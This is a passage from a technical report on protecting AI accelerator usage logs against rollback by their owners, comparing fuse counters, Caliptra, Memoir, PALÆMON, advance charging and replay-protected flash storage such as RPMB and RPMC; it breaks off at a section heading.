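The reference accelerator runs for 43,800 hours. If it has 256 spare fuses, it can burn one every 171 hours, or about once a week. An owner could then remove up to a week of log at each restart. If each step uses three fuses, the interval grows to about three weeks.

A counter of this size is realistic. Microchip's *Holding Registers* lists a fuse-backed 255-bit anti-rollback counter in one of its chips, and Caliptra reserves 256 bits to track changes of ownership. An existing accelerator may have far fewer unused bits. Petrie guesses at "maybe 10s or 100s of unused bits" and says it is unclear how much secure space remains on Nvidia's H100. That space may not be on the processor die, because the product brief that Petrie quotes attributes the H100 NVL's rollback protection to a device called the CEC, which checks the firmware before the processor boots.

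| Fuses | Interval with one fuse per step | Interval with three fuses per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.5 days | 114 days |
| 256 | 7.1 days | 21.5 days |
| 500 | 3.7 days | 11 days |
| 984 | 1.9 days | 5.6 days |
| 131,400 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |

CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* describes two areas that Caliptra's standard memory map leaves to the chip designer. The row for 984 fuses corresponds to the larger one. Even if the designer used that whole area for a usage log, the loss window would be almost two days.

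The last row is more encouraging. At one square micrometre each, 131,400 fuses would cover about 0.13 square millimetres, while the largest accelerator dies measure around 800 square millimetres. Even if the circuits for burning and reading the fuses made the array ten times larger, it would take up less than 0.2 percent of such a die. A large array is therefore physically practical, and current chips have few fuses because designers had no reason to include more. One-minute checkpoints are harder to justify because they would need nearly 7.9 million fuses, which would take up about one percent of the die before counting the surrounding circuits.

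Antifuses are the natural choice for a large array, because commercial eFuse blocks usually hold a few thousand bits while antifuse blocks can hold millions. The manufacturer would still have to show that the chip can burn fuses reliably tens of thousands of times while hot and under load, because most fuses today are burned in the factory or on a few occasions afterwards.

For existing chips, O'Gara and colleagues are right to reserve unary counting for rare events, such as licence activations. Petrie's licensing scheme just about fits. With his example licence of just under eight days, five years of continuous work would use 237 licences, and so 237 fuses without redundancy, or more if power cuts end some licences early. If there are too few fuses, Petrie suggests making each licence larger. A usage log can also use fewer increments, but only if other parts of the design support this.

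### Burning a fuse at each boot

The chip could instead burn one fuse each time it starts, so 256 fuses would last for 256 boots. That allows about one boot a week for five years, which may be plenty for a machine on a long training run. A cloud provider that restarts each chip twice a day between customers would use up the fuses in 128 days.

Burning a fuse only at boot also gives weaker protection than the weekly schedule if the chip rarely restarts. All checkpoints between two boots carry the same count, so after a restart the chip cannot distinguish the last from the first. The loss window is the time since the previous boot, which could be months.

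The chip also needs a rule for what happens when the fuses run out. Caliptra keeps enforcing the highest firmware version that its fuses can record. This is reasonable for firmware, because the chip still rejects every lower version. But a usage log would lose its rollback protection for the rest of the chip's life, because every later checkpoint would carry the final count and the owner could replace a newer one with an older one. An owner could use up the fuses on purpose in less than a day, with 256 boots at five minutes per restart.

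A usage log therefore needs a stricter rule. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a counter that limits attempts to change the device's life-cycle state, such as moving it from testing to production. Failed attempts count too, so an attacker cannot keep guessing the secret that authorises a change. After 24 attempts, the device rejects any more and stays in its current state. An accelerator could similarly stop computing once its fuses run out, or require the verifier's permission at each boot. Either rule removes the owner's reason to exhaust the counter, but an honest buyer of a used, heavily restarted chip would get only the remaining fuses.

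### Fuse counters in existing designs

Chipmakers already use fuse counters, mostly to reject old firmware. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes how the company's DRIVE platform for vehicles checks the software's version at boot against a number held in a fuse.

Caliptra does the same but separates the version that is running from the oldest version the chip will accept. A device can run version 10 while its fuses still permit version 7, so its operator can return to an earlier release if the new one causes trouble. The operator decides when to make the higher minimum permanent. Caliptra reserves 128 bits for the minimum version of its own main firmware. This allows 128 versions if the fuse hardware keeps its own spare copies, or 42 if three copies have to share the 128 bits, and either is more than enough for firmware.

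Only code in Caliptra's read-only memory burns the version fuses, and it does so at boot, before any replaceable firmware has control. Updating a usage log on a regular schedule would require burning fuses while the accelerator is working, which would lose some of this protection. The risk is limited because compromised firmware could waste fuses but not restore them. The more general fuse-writing command in Caliptra's design accepts only authorised callers and fails if a caller tries to change a burned bit back to 0.

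The closest precedent for a protected log is a scheme for recording who owns a device. Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA proposed it in a specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The owner installs a key so that the device runs only firmware the owner has approved. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, Caliptra keeps this key in a record on ordinary flash, which the design does not assume to be secure.

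Caliptra protects the record by combining a fuse counter with a secret that never leaves the chip. If K is that secret and c is the number of burned fuses, the chip derives a key

k = KDF(K, c)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a new key. The chip computes an authentication code for the record with k and checks the code at boot. Each time someone locks or unlocks ownership, the chip burns one more fuse. The value of c changes, so k changes as well, and an old record fails the check. The owner can keep as many backups as they like, but only those made for the current fuse count will work.

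The order of the steps also reduces the risk of a lockout. When someone locks ownership, Caliptra writes the new record with the key for c + 1. After a reset, it checks that the record is valid and only then burns the fuse. If power fails before the burn, the device stays in its previous state, and if power fails afterwards, the new record is already in storage.

The same construction could protect a usage log, with a checkpoint in place of the ownership record, but the log's state changes much more often. Locking and later unlocking a device uses two fuses, so 256 fuses allow 128 changes of owner, far more than any accelerator will need. At one fuse per hourly checkpoint, the same 256 fuses would last less than eleven days.

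### Qualcomm's randomly chosen fuses

*Integrated Circuit Data Protection* (Le Roy, Muthukumaran and Tamagno, 2025), a European patent from the chip designer Qualcomm, describes a counter that changes often but burns fuses only when power starts or stops. Like the ownership scheme, the design protects data in off-chip memory with an authentication code that depends on the fuses.

At startup, the chip reads its fuses and burns at least one more, which it can choose at random from the unburned ones. It then copies the pattern into working memory and marks a few more unburned fuses in that copy. The burned and marked fuses together form the counter value for the authentication code. Each time the chip writes data to the outside memory, it marks a new random selection, which changes the code without burning a fuse. When the chip detects that it is about to lose power, it burns the fuses in the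 latest selection. A small battery or capacitor can supply the energy.

In the patent's example, the chip burns one fuse at startup and four at shutdown. At that rate, 256 fuses last for about 51 power cycles, but the chip can update its data any number of times within each cycle. The limit of n increments still holds, because the fuses record only the last update in each cycle and the earlier ones exist only in working memory. Random selections could occasionally repeat, which would make an old copy valid again. The patent also describes a variant that works through combinations systematically.

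Choosing at random which fuse to burn may make tampering with a read harder, though it doesn't save any fuses. To bring back an old value, an attacker would have to make exactly the right fuses read as unburned, and those fuses would be scattered over the array in places the attacker doesn't know.

The design depends on the chip having enough energy and warning to save its last selection. If the owner disables the backup supply and cuts the power, the chip loses that selection and can no longer verify its stored data. It also rejects older copies, because it burns another fuse at the next startup. This keeps a thief from using old data on a phone, but an accelerator's owner with something to hide could cut the power deliberately to make the latest log unverifiable. The chip therefore must not silently start a new log.

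The patent's main purpose is to destroy access to data. If the chip detects an unauthorised firmware update, it burns extra fuses so that the new firmware cannot reconstruct the value that protects the stored data.

### Missed burns and altered reads

An attacker who cannot restore a burned fuse can still defeat the counter in two ways. They can stop a fuse from burning, so the count stays at its old value, or interfere with a later read, so the chip gets a lower count than the fuses hold. In both cases the chip would accept a stale log.

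Burning a fuse takes more voltage or current than normal operation, and the owner controls the machine's power supply, so the owner could cause a burn to fail. An accelerator that doesn't check the result may then record a checkpoint that its fuses never registered. To prevent this, it should read the fuse back after each burn and refuse further work until the new count appears. Caliptra does such a read-back for some of its minimum versions. The read-back should apply a stricter threshold than a normal read, so that a half-burned fuse doesn't pass.

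A power cut during the burn is less of a problem. The CHIPS Alliance points out that a partial burn can never lower this type of count, and that the chip can finish the burn at the next boot.

Reading back does not protect later reads. Many chips copy their fuses into registers at power-on and use those copies from then on, so one wrong read can persist until the next restart. The chip can read the fuses several times under different conditions and stop if the results disagree. OpenTitan checks its counter continuously after startup and raises an internal alarm at any mismatch. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible, as makers of game consoles and phones have learned from their anti-downgrade fuses.

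Strict checks again risk locking out honest owners, because some fuses will fail to burn even without tampering. With a unary counter, the chip can simply try the next fuse, since only the number of burned fuses matters. The chip should stop only after several failures in a row, which are more likely to be caused by a faulty or manipulated power supply than by a run of bad fuses.

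## Getting by with few counter updates

A counter that can be incremented only a few hundred or a few thousand times may still protect a log for years if the chip updates it rarely. Several systems limit counter updates in this way, mostly for software on ordinary servers, where hardware counters are slow and wear out. As a result, most of these systems handle sudden power failures less well.

### Memoir's summary of past requests

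Parno and colleagues designed Memoir for computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip with a little nonvolatile memory. They expected that memory to last for about 100,000 writes. A program that wrote to it once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. With writes at full speed, even the slowest of the three TPMs they tested would reach the limit in under three hours.

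Memoir protects a module, a small piece of software that takes a request, updates its state and returns a response. The module encrypts its state and hands it to the untrusted computer for storage as a snapshot. In the TPM it keeps only a key and a history summary, which is a single hash that covers every request so far. If rₙ is the nth request, the summary is

sₙ = H(sₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

with s₀ = 0. This is the log's hash chain with requests in place of entries. Each snapshot carries the summary that was current when the module produced it, so the module can recognise an old snapshot by comparing the two.

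The summary also lets the module recover from a crash that would lock out a device with a simple counter. The computer writes request 8 to disk before sending it to the module. The module then changes the protected summary from s₇ to s₈, carries out the request and returns snapshot 8. If the power fails before snapshot 8 reaches the disk, the computer still has snapshot 7 and request 8, and it sends both to the module. The module takes s₇ from the snapshot and computes H(s₇ ‖ r₈). The result matches the protected s₈, so the module carries out request 8 again. Any other request would give a different hash, and the module would refuse it.

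Repeating a request is harmless because the module is deterministic. The same state and request always produce the same response, so the user learns nothing new. The module must also update the summary before it starts processing the request. Otherwise, a user could guess a password, cut the power when a long delay revealed that the guess was wrong, and leave the module with no record of the attempt.

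On the test computer, rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request: 43 for writing the request to disk and 33 for writing the summary to the TPM. Basic Memoir is practical for an accelerator that saves its log every hour, because the delay would be negligible and five years of logging would use 43,800 of the 100,000 writes. Saving the log every minute would wear out the TPM's memory in about 69 days.

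Unlike Memoir, which records a request before acting on it, a usage log records work that the chip has already done. If the owner cuts the power before the chip saves an entry, no record of that work exists.

### Two writes per boot

A second version, Memoir-Opt, avoids writing to nonvolatile memory at each request. It uses a TPM register that keeps its value while the machine runs and resets to zero when it restarts. Software can change this register only by extending it, meaning the TPM replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and a new input, so software cannot set the register to a value of its choice.

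Memoir-Opt splits the history summary into a part N in nonvolatile memory and a part P in the register. Each request changes only P, so requests don't wear out the nonvolatile memory. Just before the machine shuts down, a save routine replaces N with H(N ‖ P), so N covers the whole history and P can safely return to zero.

This alone would not stop an owner who disconnects the backup supply and cuts the power, because the save routine would never run. P would return to zero, N would keep its value from the last power-on, and the module would accept the snapshot from that power-on. To prevent this, Memoir-Opt keeps a guard bit in nonvolatile memory. The module sets the bit when P first changes, and the save routine clears it. If the bit is set and P is zero, the machine stopped without saving, and the module will not continue. The module also mixes a secret into every extension so that the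 owner cannot rebuild an earlier value of P after such a stop.

Memoir-Opt writes to nonvolatile memory twice per boot, once to set the guard bit and once to save the summary and clear the bit. Parno and colleagues estimate that a TPM would last over 136 years at this rate. Since 100,000 writes allow 50,000 boots, the estimate corresponds to one boot a day. Memoir-Opt saves only 17 milliseconds per request, because reading and extending the register takes 16 milliseconds.

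Memoir-Opt's drawback is that it needs an uninterruptible power supply to give the save routine time to run. It can survive an operating-system crash but not an unexpected loss of power. Parno and colleagues planned to start the routine from a special processor mode that works even if the operating system has crashed, but they did not build this. Making sure the routine runs is the hardest part for accelerators, because the owner controls both the main power supply and the backup.

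They also suggested building a small fast memory and a capacitor into the TPM itself, much like the capacitor-backed counter that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Wear would then depend on the number of shutdowns rather than the number of updates. The current TPM standard has a related feature called orderly counters.

Schemes like this are easy to get wrong. Parno and colleagues wrote a machine-checked safety proof of 5,816 steps, which covers the design but not the code. In *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (2021), Jangid, Chen and colleagues used an automated prover to examine three open-source applications for SGX, an Intel processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. They found a state-continuity flaw in each, including one in the handling of a monotonic counter. This shows that working developers make these mistakes, though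 not how often, because the team picked applications they knew had such problems. An accelerator's owner would have years to look for such a flaw.

### One flipped bit per update

Ariadne, a 2016 system by Strackx and Piessens, updates the counter at every state change but reduces wear by flipping only one bit each time.

Ordinary binary counting flips more bits than necessary. Going from 7 to 8, for example, changes 0111 to 1000, which flips all four. A Gray code is an ordering of the binary patterns in which neighbours differ in exactly one bit. The best-known Gray code still flips one bit in half of all updates, so that cell wears out long before the others. Ariadne uses a balanced Gray code, which spreads the flips as evenly as possible. One with four bits runs

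0000, 1000, 1100, 1101, 1111, 1110, 1010, 0010, 0110, 0100, 0101, 0111, 0011, 1011, 1001, 0001

and then returns to 0000. The table counts flips over the full cycle of 16 updates.

| Way of counting | Flips of each cell | Total flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 30 |
| Standard Gray code | 2, 2, 4, 8 | 16 |
| Balanced Gray code | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 |

A real counter must stop before it returns to 0000, or old states would become valid again. With 16 cells, the code has 65,536 values, enough for the reference accelerator's 43,800 hourly checkpoints. No cell would flip more than 4,096 times, whereas the busiest cell in a binary counter would flip 43,800 times.

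The trick fails on fuses because they can't turn a 1 back into a 0. The four-bit sequence above reaches 1111 after four updates, and the next update has to clear a bit. Flash benefits less than MRAM or RRAM because it can set single bits but can clear them only in whole blocks.

If an accelerator has a few kilobytes of rewritable memory, rotating checkpoints through several slots spreads the wear as well as Ariadne's code does, and it stores the hash itself. Ariadne's code is more useful if the chip has room for only a few bytes.

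### One increment per run

*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga et al., 2020) describes PALÆMON, a service that gives keys to programs running under SGX and stores the latest hash of each program's files. A restarted program can check with PALÆMON whether its files are current. PALÆMON's own database then needs protection against rollback, but SGX's counters could increment at most 20 times a second and wore out under constant use.

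PALÆMON increments the hardware counter, c, once per run. At startup, it checks that c equals v, the version number in the database, and exits if they differ. Before accepting any requests, it raises c by one and confirms that c is now v + 1. A higher value would mean that somebody had started a second copy of the service. While the service runs, v stays one behind c, so no copy of the database from that period can start the service again. PALÆMON raises v to match c only during a clean shutdown, after it finishes its remaining requests.

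This leaves no usable old copy to roll back to, because copies from earlier runs have a lower v and copies from the current run are one step behind. The method is also fast because the hardware counter no longer limits the rate of updates. In tests by Gregor and colleagues, counters kept in protected files ran at about 682,000 increments a second, compared with 13 for hardware counters.

After a crash, however, v remains one behind c, so the service can never restart from that database. Gregor and colleagues deliberately treat a crash as an attack because they assume well-maintained machines with backup power and expect to switch to another instance of the service after an unplanned outage.

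An accelerator has no second instance that holds its log. PALÆMON's rule would lock out a chip at every unplanned power cut. In the earlier illustration, that is 100,000 lockouts a year, compared with about 170 for a simple counter with saves every minute. The rule could work only with a recovery path, and PALÆMON has one for the programs it serves. In strict mode, a program that stopped without reporting its final hash may restart only after a board of stakeholders approves. A verifier could approve restarts for accelerators, but it would have to decide around 270 times a day whether a power cut was part of an attack.

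### Batching and asynchronous counters

A simpler way to reduce counter updates is to have each one cover many changes. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes this for a database that would periodically write a hash of its whole contents to a trusted counter. The administrator can adjust the size of the buffer. A larger buffer means fewer updates but a longer window in which changes can be lost.

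*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for virtual machines that keep their data secret from the host, defines the trade-off more precisely. It groups operations into epochs and registers each epoch with a trusted counter outside the virtual machine. In blocking mode, it holds back further changes until it has saved and registered the current epoch, so a crash loses at most one epoch. In non-blocking mode, it accepts new changes during registration, so a crash can lose two.

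*ADAM-CS*, a counter service for cloud applications, is similarly asynchronous. Applications don't wait for each increment, which takes tens of milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so their most recent transactions are briefly exposed to rollback. *CRISP* (2024), which describes another storage system, says such services are faster than hardware counters but that their complexity has hindered adoption.

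Accelerators would gain little from the extra speed. A chip that stopped all work for 50 milliseconds every hour to update a counter would lose 0.0014 percent of its time. Even with updates every minute and the 82-millisecond writes of the slowest TPM that Parno and colleagues measured, the loss would be about 0.14 percent. An accelerator should therefore use blocking updates and keep its loss window at one epoch. Batching still reduces wear, and hourly checkpoints are already a form of batching.

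### When the counter moves only at boot

Advancing the counter only at boot requires the fewest updates. But, as with burning one fuse per boot, the owner can still roll back to any checkpoint from the latest run, including the first, unless the design adds another safeguard.

| Restarts | Restarts in five years | Loss window |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a day | 3,650 | 12 hours |
| Once a week | 260 | 168 hours |
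| Once a month | 60 | 730 hours |
| Once a year | 5 | 8,760 hours |

Frequent restarts shorten the window but don't reduce the total an owner can hide. An owner who goes back to the first checkpoint of the run at every restart can erase nearly all 43,800 hours in each row. The log would then show 3,650 starts, or five, and almost no work by the chip.

A per-boot counter still has some value because once the chip restarts, nobody can remove log entries from the previous run. An owner who learns of an investigation in June can erase the log of the current run, but not the log of a run that ended in March.

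A design can also protect the current run by saving the latest state whenever the chip stops, as Memoir-Opt does, or by recording usage before the chip begins the work.

### A fuse counter beside a powered memory

The Broadcom patent *System, apparatus, and method for anti-replay protection of data* (Buer, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a security chip that protects an external memory, such as the flash in a smartcard. The chip has a rarely updated counter made of fuses or antifuses, a small memory that a battery keeps powered, and a capacitor for emergencies.

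Whenever the external data changes, the chip computes a hash from the data and the counter and stores it in the battery-backed memory, without advancing the counter. At boot, the chip recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the data is current and the chip doesn't burn a fuse. A switch can turn off the rest of the chip to save power while the small memory stays on, so an ordinary restart doesn't use up a fuse.

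When the main supply fails, the capacitor keeps the chip running long enough to copy the hash to the external memory. At the next boot, the chip accepts the data if it matches that copy. It then raises the counter and computes a new hash, which makes the exposed copy useless. Most valid hashes for older data never left the chip, and any that did belong to a lower counter value. With 256 fuses, this counter would last for 256 complete losses of power, however many times the chip updated its log in between.

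When neither comparison succeeds, the chip in the patent erases the external memory, restores its factory settings and raises the counter. This suits a smartcard, where the attacker wants to keep an old balance, but the erasure is a weak point for usage logs. As with Qualcomm's design, an accelerator's owner may want to lose the log, and could do so here by interfering with the capacitor or damaging the stored data. An accelerator should instead keep what remains of the log and charge the owner for the missing period.

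### Charging for usage in advance

If the chip records usage before it happens, the owner can no longer hide it by cutting the power. The chip adds an allowance, such as 24 hours of use, to a running total in protected memory before it starts computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip adds another before continuing. This restores the record-first order that makes Memoir safe. Petrie's offline licences already work similarly, except that the regulator issues the allowances.

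Suppose the protected total is 1,200 hours and the owner wants to hide a 20-hour training run. The chip raises the total to 1,224 before the run begins. After 20 hours, the owner cuts the power and restores the log as it stood at 1,200. The protected total is still 1,224, and the chip raises it to 1,248 before doing anything else. The rollback hides none of the 20 hours, and the owner also loses the four unused hours.

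In general, let A be the allowance, U the actual usage, and b the number of times the chip loses an unfinished allowance. The protected total T then satisfies

U ≤ T ≤ U + (b + 1)A

where the extra A is the allowance currently in use. A large allowance needs few updates but makes each crash more expensive. The table assumes five years of continuous work and one unplanned power cut a year.

| Allowance | Updates without interruptions | Most that five power cuts can add |
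|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 43,800 | 5 hours (0.01%) |
| 24 hours | 1,825 | 120 hours (0.3%) |
| 180 hours | 244 | 900 hours (2%) |

The option in the last row would need slightly fewer than 256 fuses. It would overcharge an honest owner by at most two percent, which seems acceptable for a method that needs no battery, network connection or new memory.

Frequent restarts are a bigger problem for the owner. With a 24-hour allowance, a cloud provider that restarted a chip twice a day would have 48 hours of use counted every day. PALÆMON's method can fix this if the chip has a second counter for boots. At a clean shutdown, the chip saves the unused balance, marks it with the current boot number and does no more work until it restarts. At the next boot, it raises the boot counter before using the balance, so each saved balance works only once. After a crash there is no valid balance, so the owner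 loses part of an allowance, whereas PALÆMON itself would lock the owner out. But the second counter goes up at every restart, so this version needs rewritable memory or a large fuse array.

Charging in advance, like the boot-time charge that O'Gara and colleagues mention, protects the total but does not recover missing entries. In the example, the log leaves up to 24 hours of work unexplained. The total is enough to verify a cap on total computation but not a ban on undeclared training runs, because the owner can still erase the evidence of a run by making it look like a crash, wasting only a few hours per chip.

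The verifier can respond by counting unexplained hours as the kind of use the rules restrict most. It can also compare gaps across chips. If 10,000 accelerators each have one unplanned power cut per year, about 27 will show a gap on a typical day. An owner who erased a training run on all of them would leave 10,000 gaps at once. A site-wide power failure could produce the same pattern, but the electricity company would normally have a record of it.

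### Wearing out the counter on purpose

If a design updates the counter once or twice per boot, anyone who controls the power can control how fast the counter wears out. Estimates such as Memoir's 136 years assume that the owner wants the counter to last. The next table shows how quickly a hostile owner could use up the rated writes, either by doing full restarts, at five minutes each, or by cutting the power soon after each write, at ten seconds per cycle.

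| Rated writes | Writes per boot | Full restarts | Ten-second cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 35 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 | 174 days | 6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 9.5 years | 116 days |

Worn-out rewritable memory can be more dangerous than an exhausted set of fuses. A chip can detect when it has run out of fuses by counting them, but a worn memory cell may fail to take a new value while the memory still reports success. Software that relies on that report would then keep running without rollback protection.

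As with fuses, the chip should therefore read the counter back after every write. It should also stop relying on the memory before it reaches its rated limit, since a worn cell may hold the right value at first and lose it later. In the Broadcom design, the chip needs a limit on failed validations, because each failure burns a fuse and the owner can cause failures by damaging the external data.

Designers can also slow the wear. The TPM specification that Parno and colleagues worked with only requires a counter to support one increment every five seconds. Of the three TPMs they tested, two enforced a delay of about four seconds and one had no apparent limit. A delay that short would barely slow an attack that already takes ten seconds per cycle. Designers can slow the wear more effectively by postponing the write until the chip is about to do its first work, as Memoir-Opt does with its guard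 bit. Switching the power on and off then causes no wear, and the owner has to complete a full restart to trigger each write.

Because hours are added to the protected total in advance, even full restarts raise it quickly. If every start that leads to work adds a 24-hour allowance, an owner using up 10,000 writes would add 240,000 hours to the total. That is more than five times the hours the chip could run in five years, and the verifier could demand an inspection long before the total got that high.

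## Replay-protected storage in flash devices

An accelerator can keep its latest checkpoint in an ordinary flash storage device if the device blocks attempts to restore old data. Flash makers already sell such devices, mainly for phones and PCs. The processor and the device share a secret key, and the device keeps a counter that only goes up. The device accepts a write only if the message includes the current counter value and a code that nobody can compute without the key.

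The accelerator's die has to store only the key, which fits in one-time fuses because it never changes. The flash device does all the rewriting. A paired memory die in the package would need much the same protocol, but storage makers have already standardised it for flash devices and sell parts that support it. The drawback is that the owner can reach the link between the two chips, which runs across a circuit board, and can also take the flash device off the board.

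### RPMB, message by message

The most common form of replay-protected flash storage is the replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area inside a larger storage device. It began in eMMC, a type of storage chip for phones and embedded computers. Prado's *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC* describes its three parts: a 32-byte key that can be written once and never read, a four-byte write counter, and a data area whose size is a multiple of 128 kilobytes.

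The exchange starts in the factory, where the accelerator sends the device a key K. The device stores K permanently and rejects any later attempt to change it. The accelerator sends K unencrypted, so this step has to happen where the owner cannot eavesdrop.

From then on, each write command and each reply that matters carries an authentication code computed from K and the content of the message. Suppose the device's counter stands at 7 and the accelerator wants to save a checkpoint. It sends

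(checkpoint, address, 7, code)

The device recomputes the code and compares the counter value in the command, 7, with its own counter. If the code and the counter value both match, it stores the checkpoint and raises the counter to 8. The accelerator then requests the result, and the device returns a status and the new counter value, with a code over both. If the owner records the write command and sends it again later, its code is still valid, but the device rejects it because the counter is no longer 7.

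To read, the accelerator sends the address and a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The device returns the data and the nonce with one code computed over both. The accelerator rejects a replayed reply because it contains an old nonce. After a power cut, the accelerator therefore needs only K and a source of random numbers to identify the latest checkpoint. It reads the counter in the same way before its first write. The device doesn't encrypt any of this, but an owner who reads a hash of their own log learns nothing useful.

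The write counter has 32 bits and stops at 4,294,967,295, because restarting from zero would make old write commands valid again. Once it reaches that limit, the device rejects all further writes but still answers reads. The accelerator would then have to stop computing, as with exhausted fuses. OP-TEE, open-source security software whose code Google publishes for its Coral boards, has a separate result code for an expired counter.

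### eMMC, UFS and NVMe

Two newer standards have their own versions of RPMB: UFS, which has replaced eMMC in many phones, and NVMe, the usual interface for drives in servers. The NVMe base specification (NVM Express, 2024) lists the same four operations: key programming, counter read, authenticated write and authenticated read.

| | eMMC | UFS | NVMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data block | 256 bytes | 256 bytes, or 4 kilobytes in the advanced version | 512 bytes |
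| Separate areas | 1 | up to 4 | up to 7 |
| Write counter | 32 bits | 32 bits | 32 bits |

The 48-byte checkpoint assumed for on-die memory fits in one block of any version, so the accelerator never has to split it between two writes. The advanced version in UFS 4.0 mainly saves time, which doesn't matter for a few dozen bytes an hour. Huo explains in *ufs*, a change to the Linux kernel, that this version can move more than 4 kilobytes at once and complete each operation with a single command, whereas reading the counter used to take two.

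The number of areas matters more, because several accelerators may need to share one device. Each area has its own key in UFS, according to Synopsys' *Maximizing UFS 4.0 Authentication with Advanced RPMB* (2022), as it does in NVMe. A server with eight accelerators could give seven of them an area on one NVMe drive but would need a second drive for the eighth. RPMB is also optional in NVMe, and ManKier's *nvme_id_ctrl_rpmbs* (2024) describes the field in which a drive reports whether it has any areas.

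Server drives are poorly suited to storing the checkpoint because operators replace them routinely, and each replacement would cut an accelerator off from its protected state. A flash chip soldered to the accelerator's board would normally stay there for the life of the product.

### Counters in the firmware flash

Many boards have no eMMC or UFS chip but do have SPI flash, a small chip on a serial link that holds the firmware the board needs to start. Intel's 2013 *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification (EAS)* adds replay-protected monotonic counters (RPMC) to these chips. Intel designed it to defend against attackers with physical access, who might remove and reprogram the flash chip, replace it, or put a device on the link to alter data in transit.

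Each chip has at least four 32-bit counters, and each counter has its own 256-bit root key, which the manufacturer programs once. At every power-up, the processor sends a value d, and both sides derive a working key

k = HMAC(root key, d)

where HMAC is a standard way to compute an authentication code from a key and a message. To raise a counter, the processor sends the counter's current value and a code computed with k. The flash chip adds exactly one if both are right. To read the counter, the processor sends a 96-bit tag, which does the same job as RPMB's nonce, and the flash chip returns the tag and the value with a code over both.

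Unlike RPMB, RPMC has no protected data area, so the accelerator has to include the counter value in each signed checkpoint and compare it with the RPMC counter at boot. To avoid a lockout, it can save the log before raising the counter and accept a log that is one step ahead. A power cut between the two steps then loses at most the last interval. A protected hash would do no better, so a counter alone is enough for a usage log.

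Flash wear is a manageable problem. Intel assumes that a block of flash survives 100,000 erasures and warns that a 32-bit counter may therefore need more than 32 bits of storage. The chip can mark one more bit at each step and erase the block only when it is full. A 4-kilobyte block has 32,768 bits, so two such blocks could record about 6.6 billion steps before wearing out, which is more than a 32-bit counter can count. Each chip also has a specified update interval, equal to five seconds multiplied by a power of two. Even at one update every five seconds, a 32-bit counter would take 681 years to run out.

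Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) moves the same commands, along with the keys and counters, into a PC's embedded controller, a microcontroller that handles jobs such as power management. It allows up to 256 counters and sets a target of 50 milliseconds per command, with a maximum of 100. An accelerator board with a suitable microcontroller could do the same and keep its existing flash chip. The counter would then depend on the microcontroller's firmware, which Intel requires to be signed and checked at boot. A plain flash chip accepts far fewer commands, so an attacker has fewer ways to exploit it.

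### Speed and lifetime

*CRISP*, a paper on a storage system for cloud applications, compares RPMB with the counters in TPMs and in Intel's SGX. The last column of the table shows how long each would last if the accelerator updated it once a minute.

| Counter | Limit on updates | Time to write | Time to read | Lifetime at one update a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 2 years |
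| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 7 months to 2.7 years |
| RPMB in eMMC | 4.29 billion | 19.97 ms | 3.8 ms | about 8,200 years |

With hourly updates, even the weakest TPM in the comparison would last 34 years, so endurance is no reason to prefer RPMB. At one-minute intervals, endurance becomes decisive. The reference accelerator then needs 2,628,000 updates in five years, which is more than SGX or the TPMs can support but less than a thousandth of RPMB's counter range. RPMB could support a checkpoint every second for 136 years.

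These figures come from different sources. CRISP takes the SGX and TPM values from earlier papers and uses the USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, as its model for RPMB. Its own experiments simulate an RPMB counter with those delays, so they show how fast software can run with such a counter but not how a real one ages.

The counter can hold values up to 4.29 billion, but the flash cells may wear out before it reaches that limit. If a device uses a new 16-kilobyte page for each RPMB write and its cells survive 3,000 erasures, hourly checkpoints for five years would need to spread the wear over about 240 kilobytes of flash, and one-minute checkpoints over about 14 megabytes. Storage devices hold gigabytes, but some may confine RPMB writes to a small reserved area. An accelerator maker should therefore ask its supplier for a rated number of RPMB writes rather than rely on the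 width of the counter.

Software that writes constantly can also reach the counter's limit, in 2.7 years at 19.97 milliseconds per write. CRISP can therefore optionally limit updates to one every 100 milliseconds, which extends this to 13.6 years. An accelerator's owner lacks the key needed to send writes directly, and can only trigger them by repeatedly restarting the accelerator. At one write per ten-second power cycle, the RPMB counter would last about 1,360 years.

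The owner controls the board, so they can also delay messages to the flash device or disconnect it while the accelerator runs. For this reason, CRISP has an optional time limit that halts the program if a counter update takes too long. For an accelerator, the limit has to be mandatory, and computing must stop if the device has not confirmed a checkpoint within, say, a minute of when it is due. Otherwise the owner could disconnect the flash device in January, run the accelerator until June, and then restart it from January's checkpoint.

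### Where the key lives

RPMB and RPMC both use a shared secret key, so anyone who learns it can impersonate either the accelerator or the flash device. They could send the device a valid write containing an old checkpoint, or replace the device with one that returns any data they choose. The accelerator therefore has to store the key where the owner can't read it, which on an advanced logic process means in fuses.

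The accelerator can derive the storage key without using extra fuses. It already needs a protected secret to sign its log, and it can apply a key derivation function to such a secret, as Caliptra does for its ownership record. Storing a separate 256-bit key would take 256 fuses, which is all that some designs have to spare. The secret must differ from chip to chip, because if a manufacturer used one key for a whole product line, an attacker who opened a single accelerator in a laboratory could roll back the logs of all the others.

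The flash device also holds a copy of the key, and its maker may not have designed it to withstand the same laboratory equipment. An attacker might extract the key from the device, or bypass its controller and copy the raw flash cells, including the counter. An NVMe drive is more exposed than an eMMC chip because its controller and flash usually sit in separate packages. As with the paired memory die, these attacks are a threat mainly in the openly adversarial context. Verifiers would still have to trust a storage supplier that had no part in designing the accelerator.

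### The blank replacement

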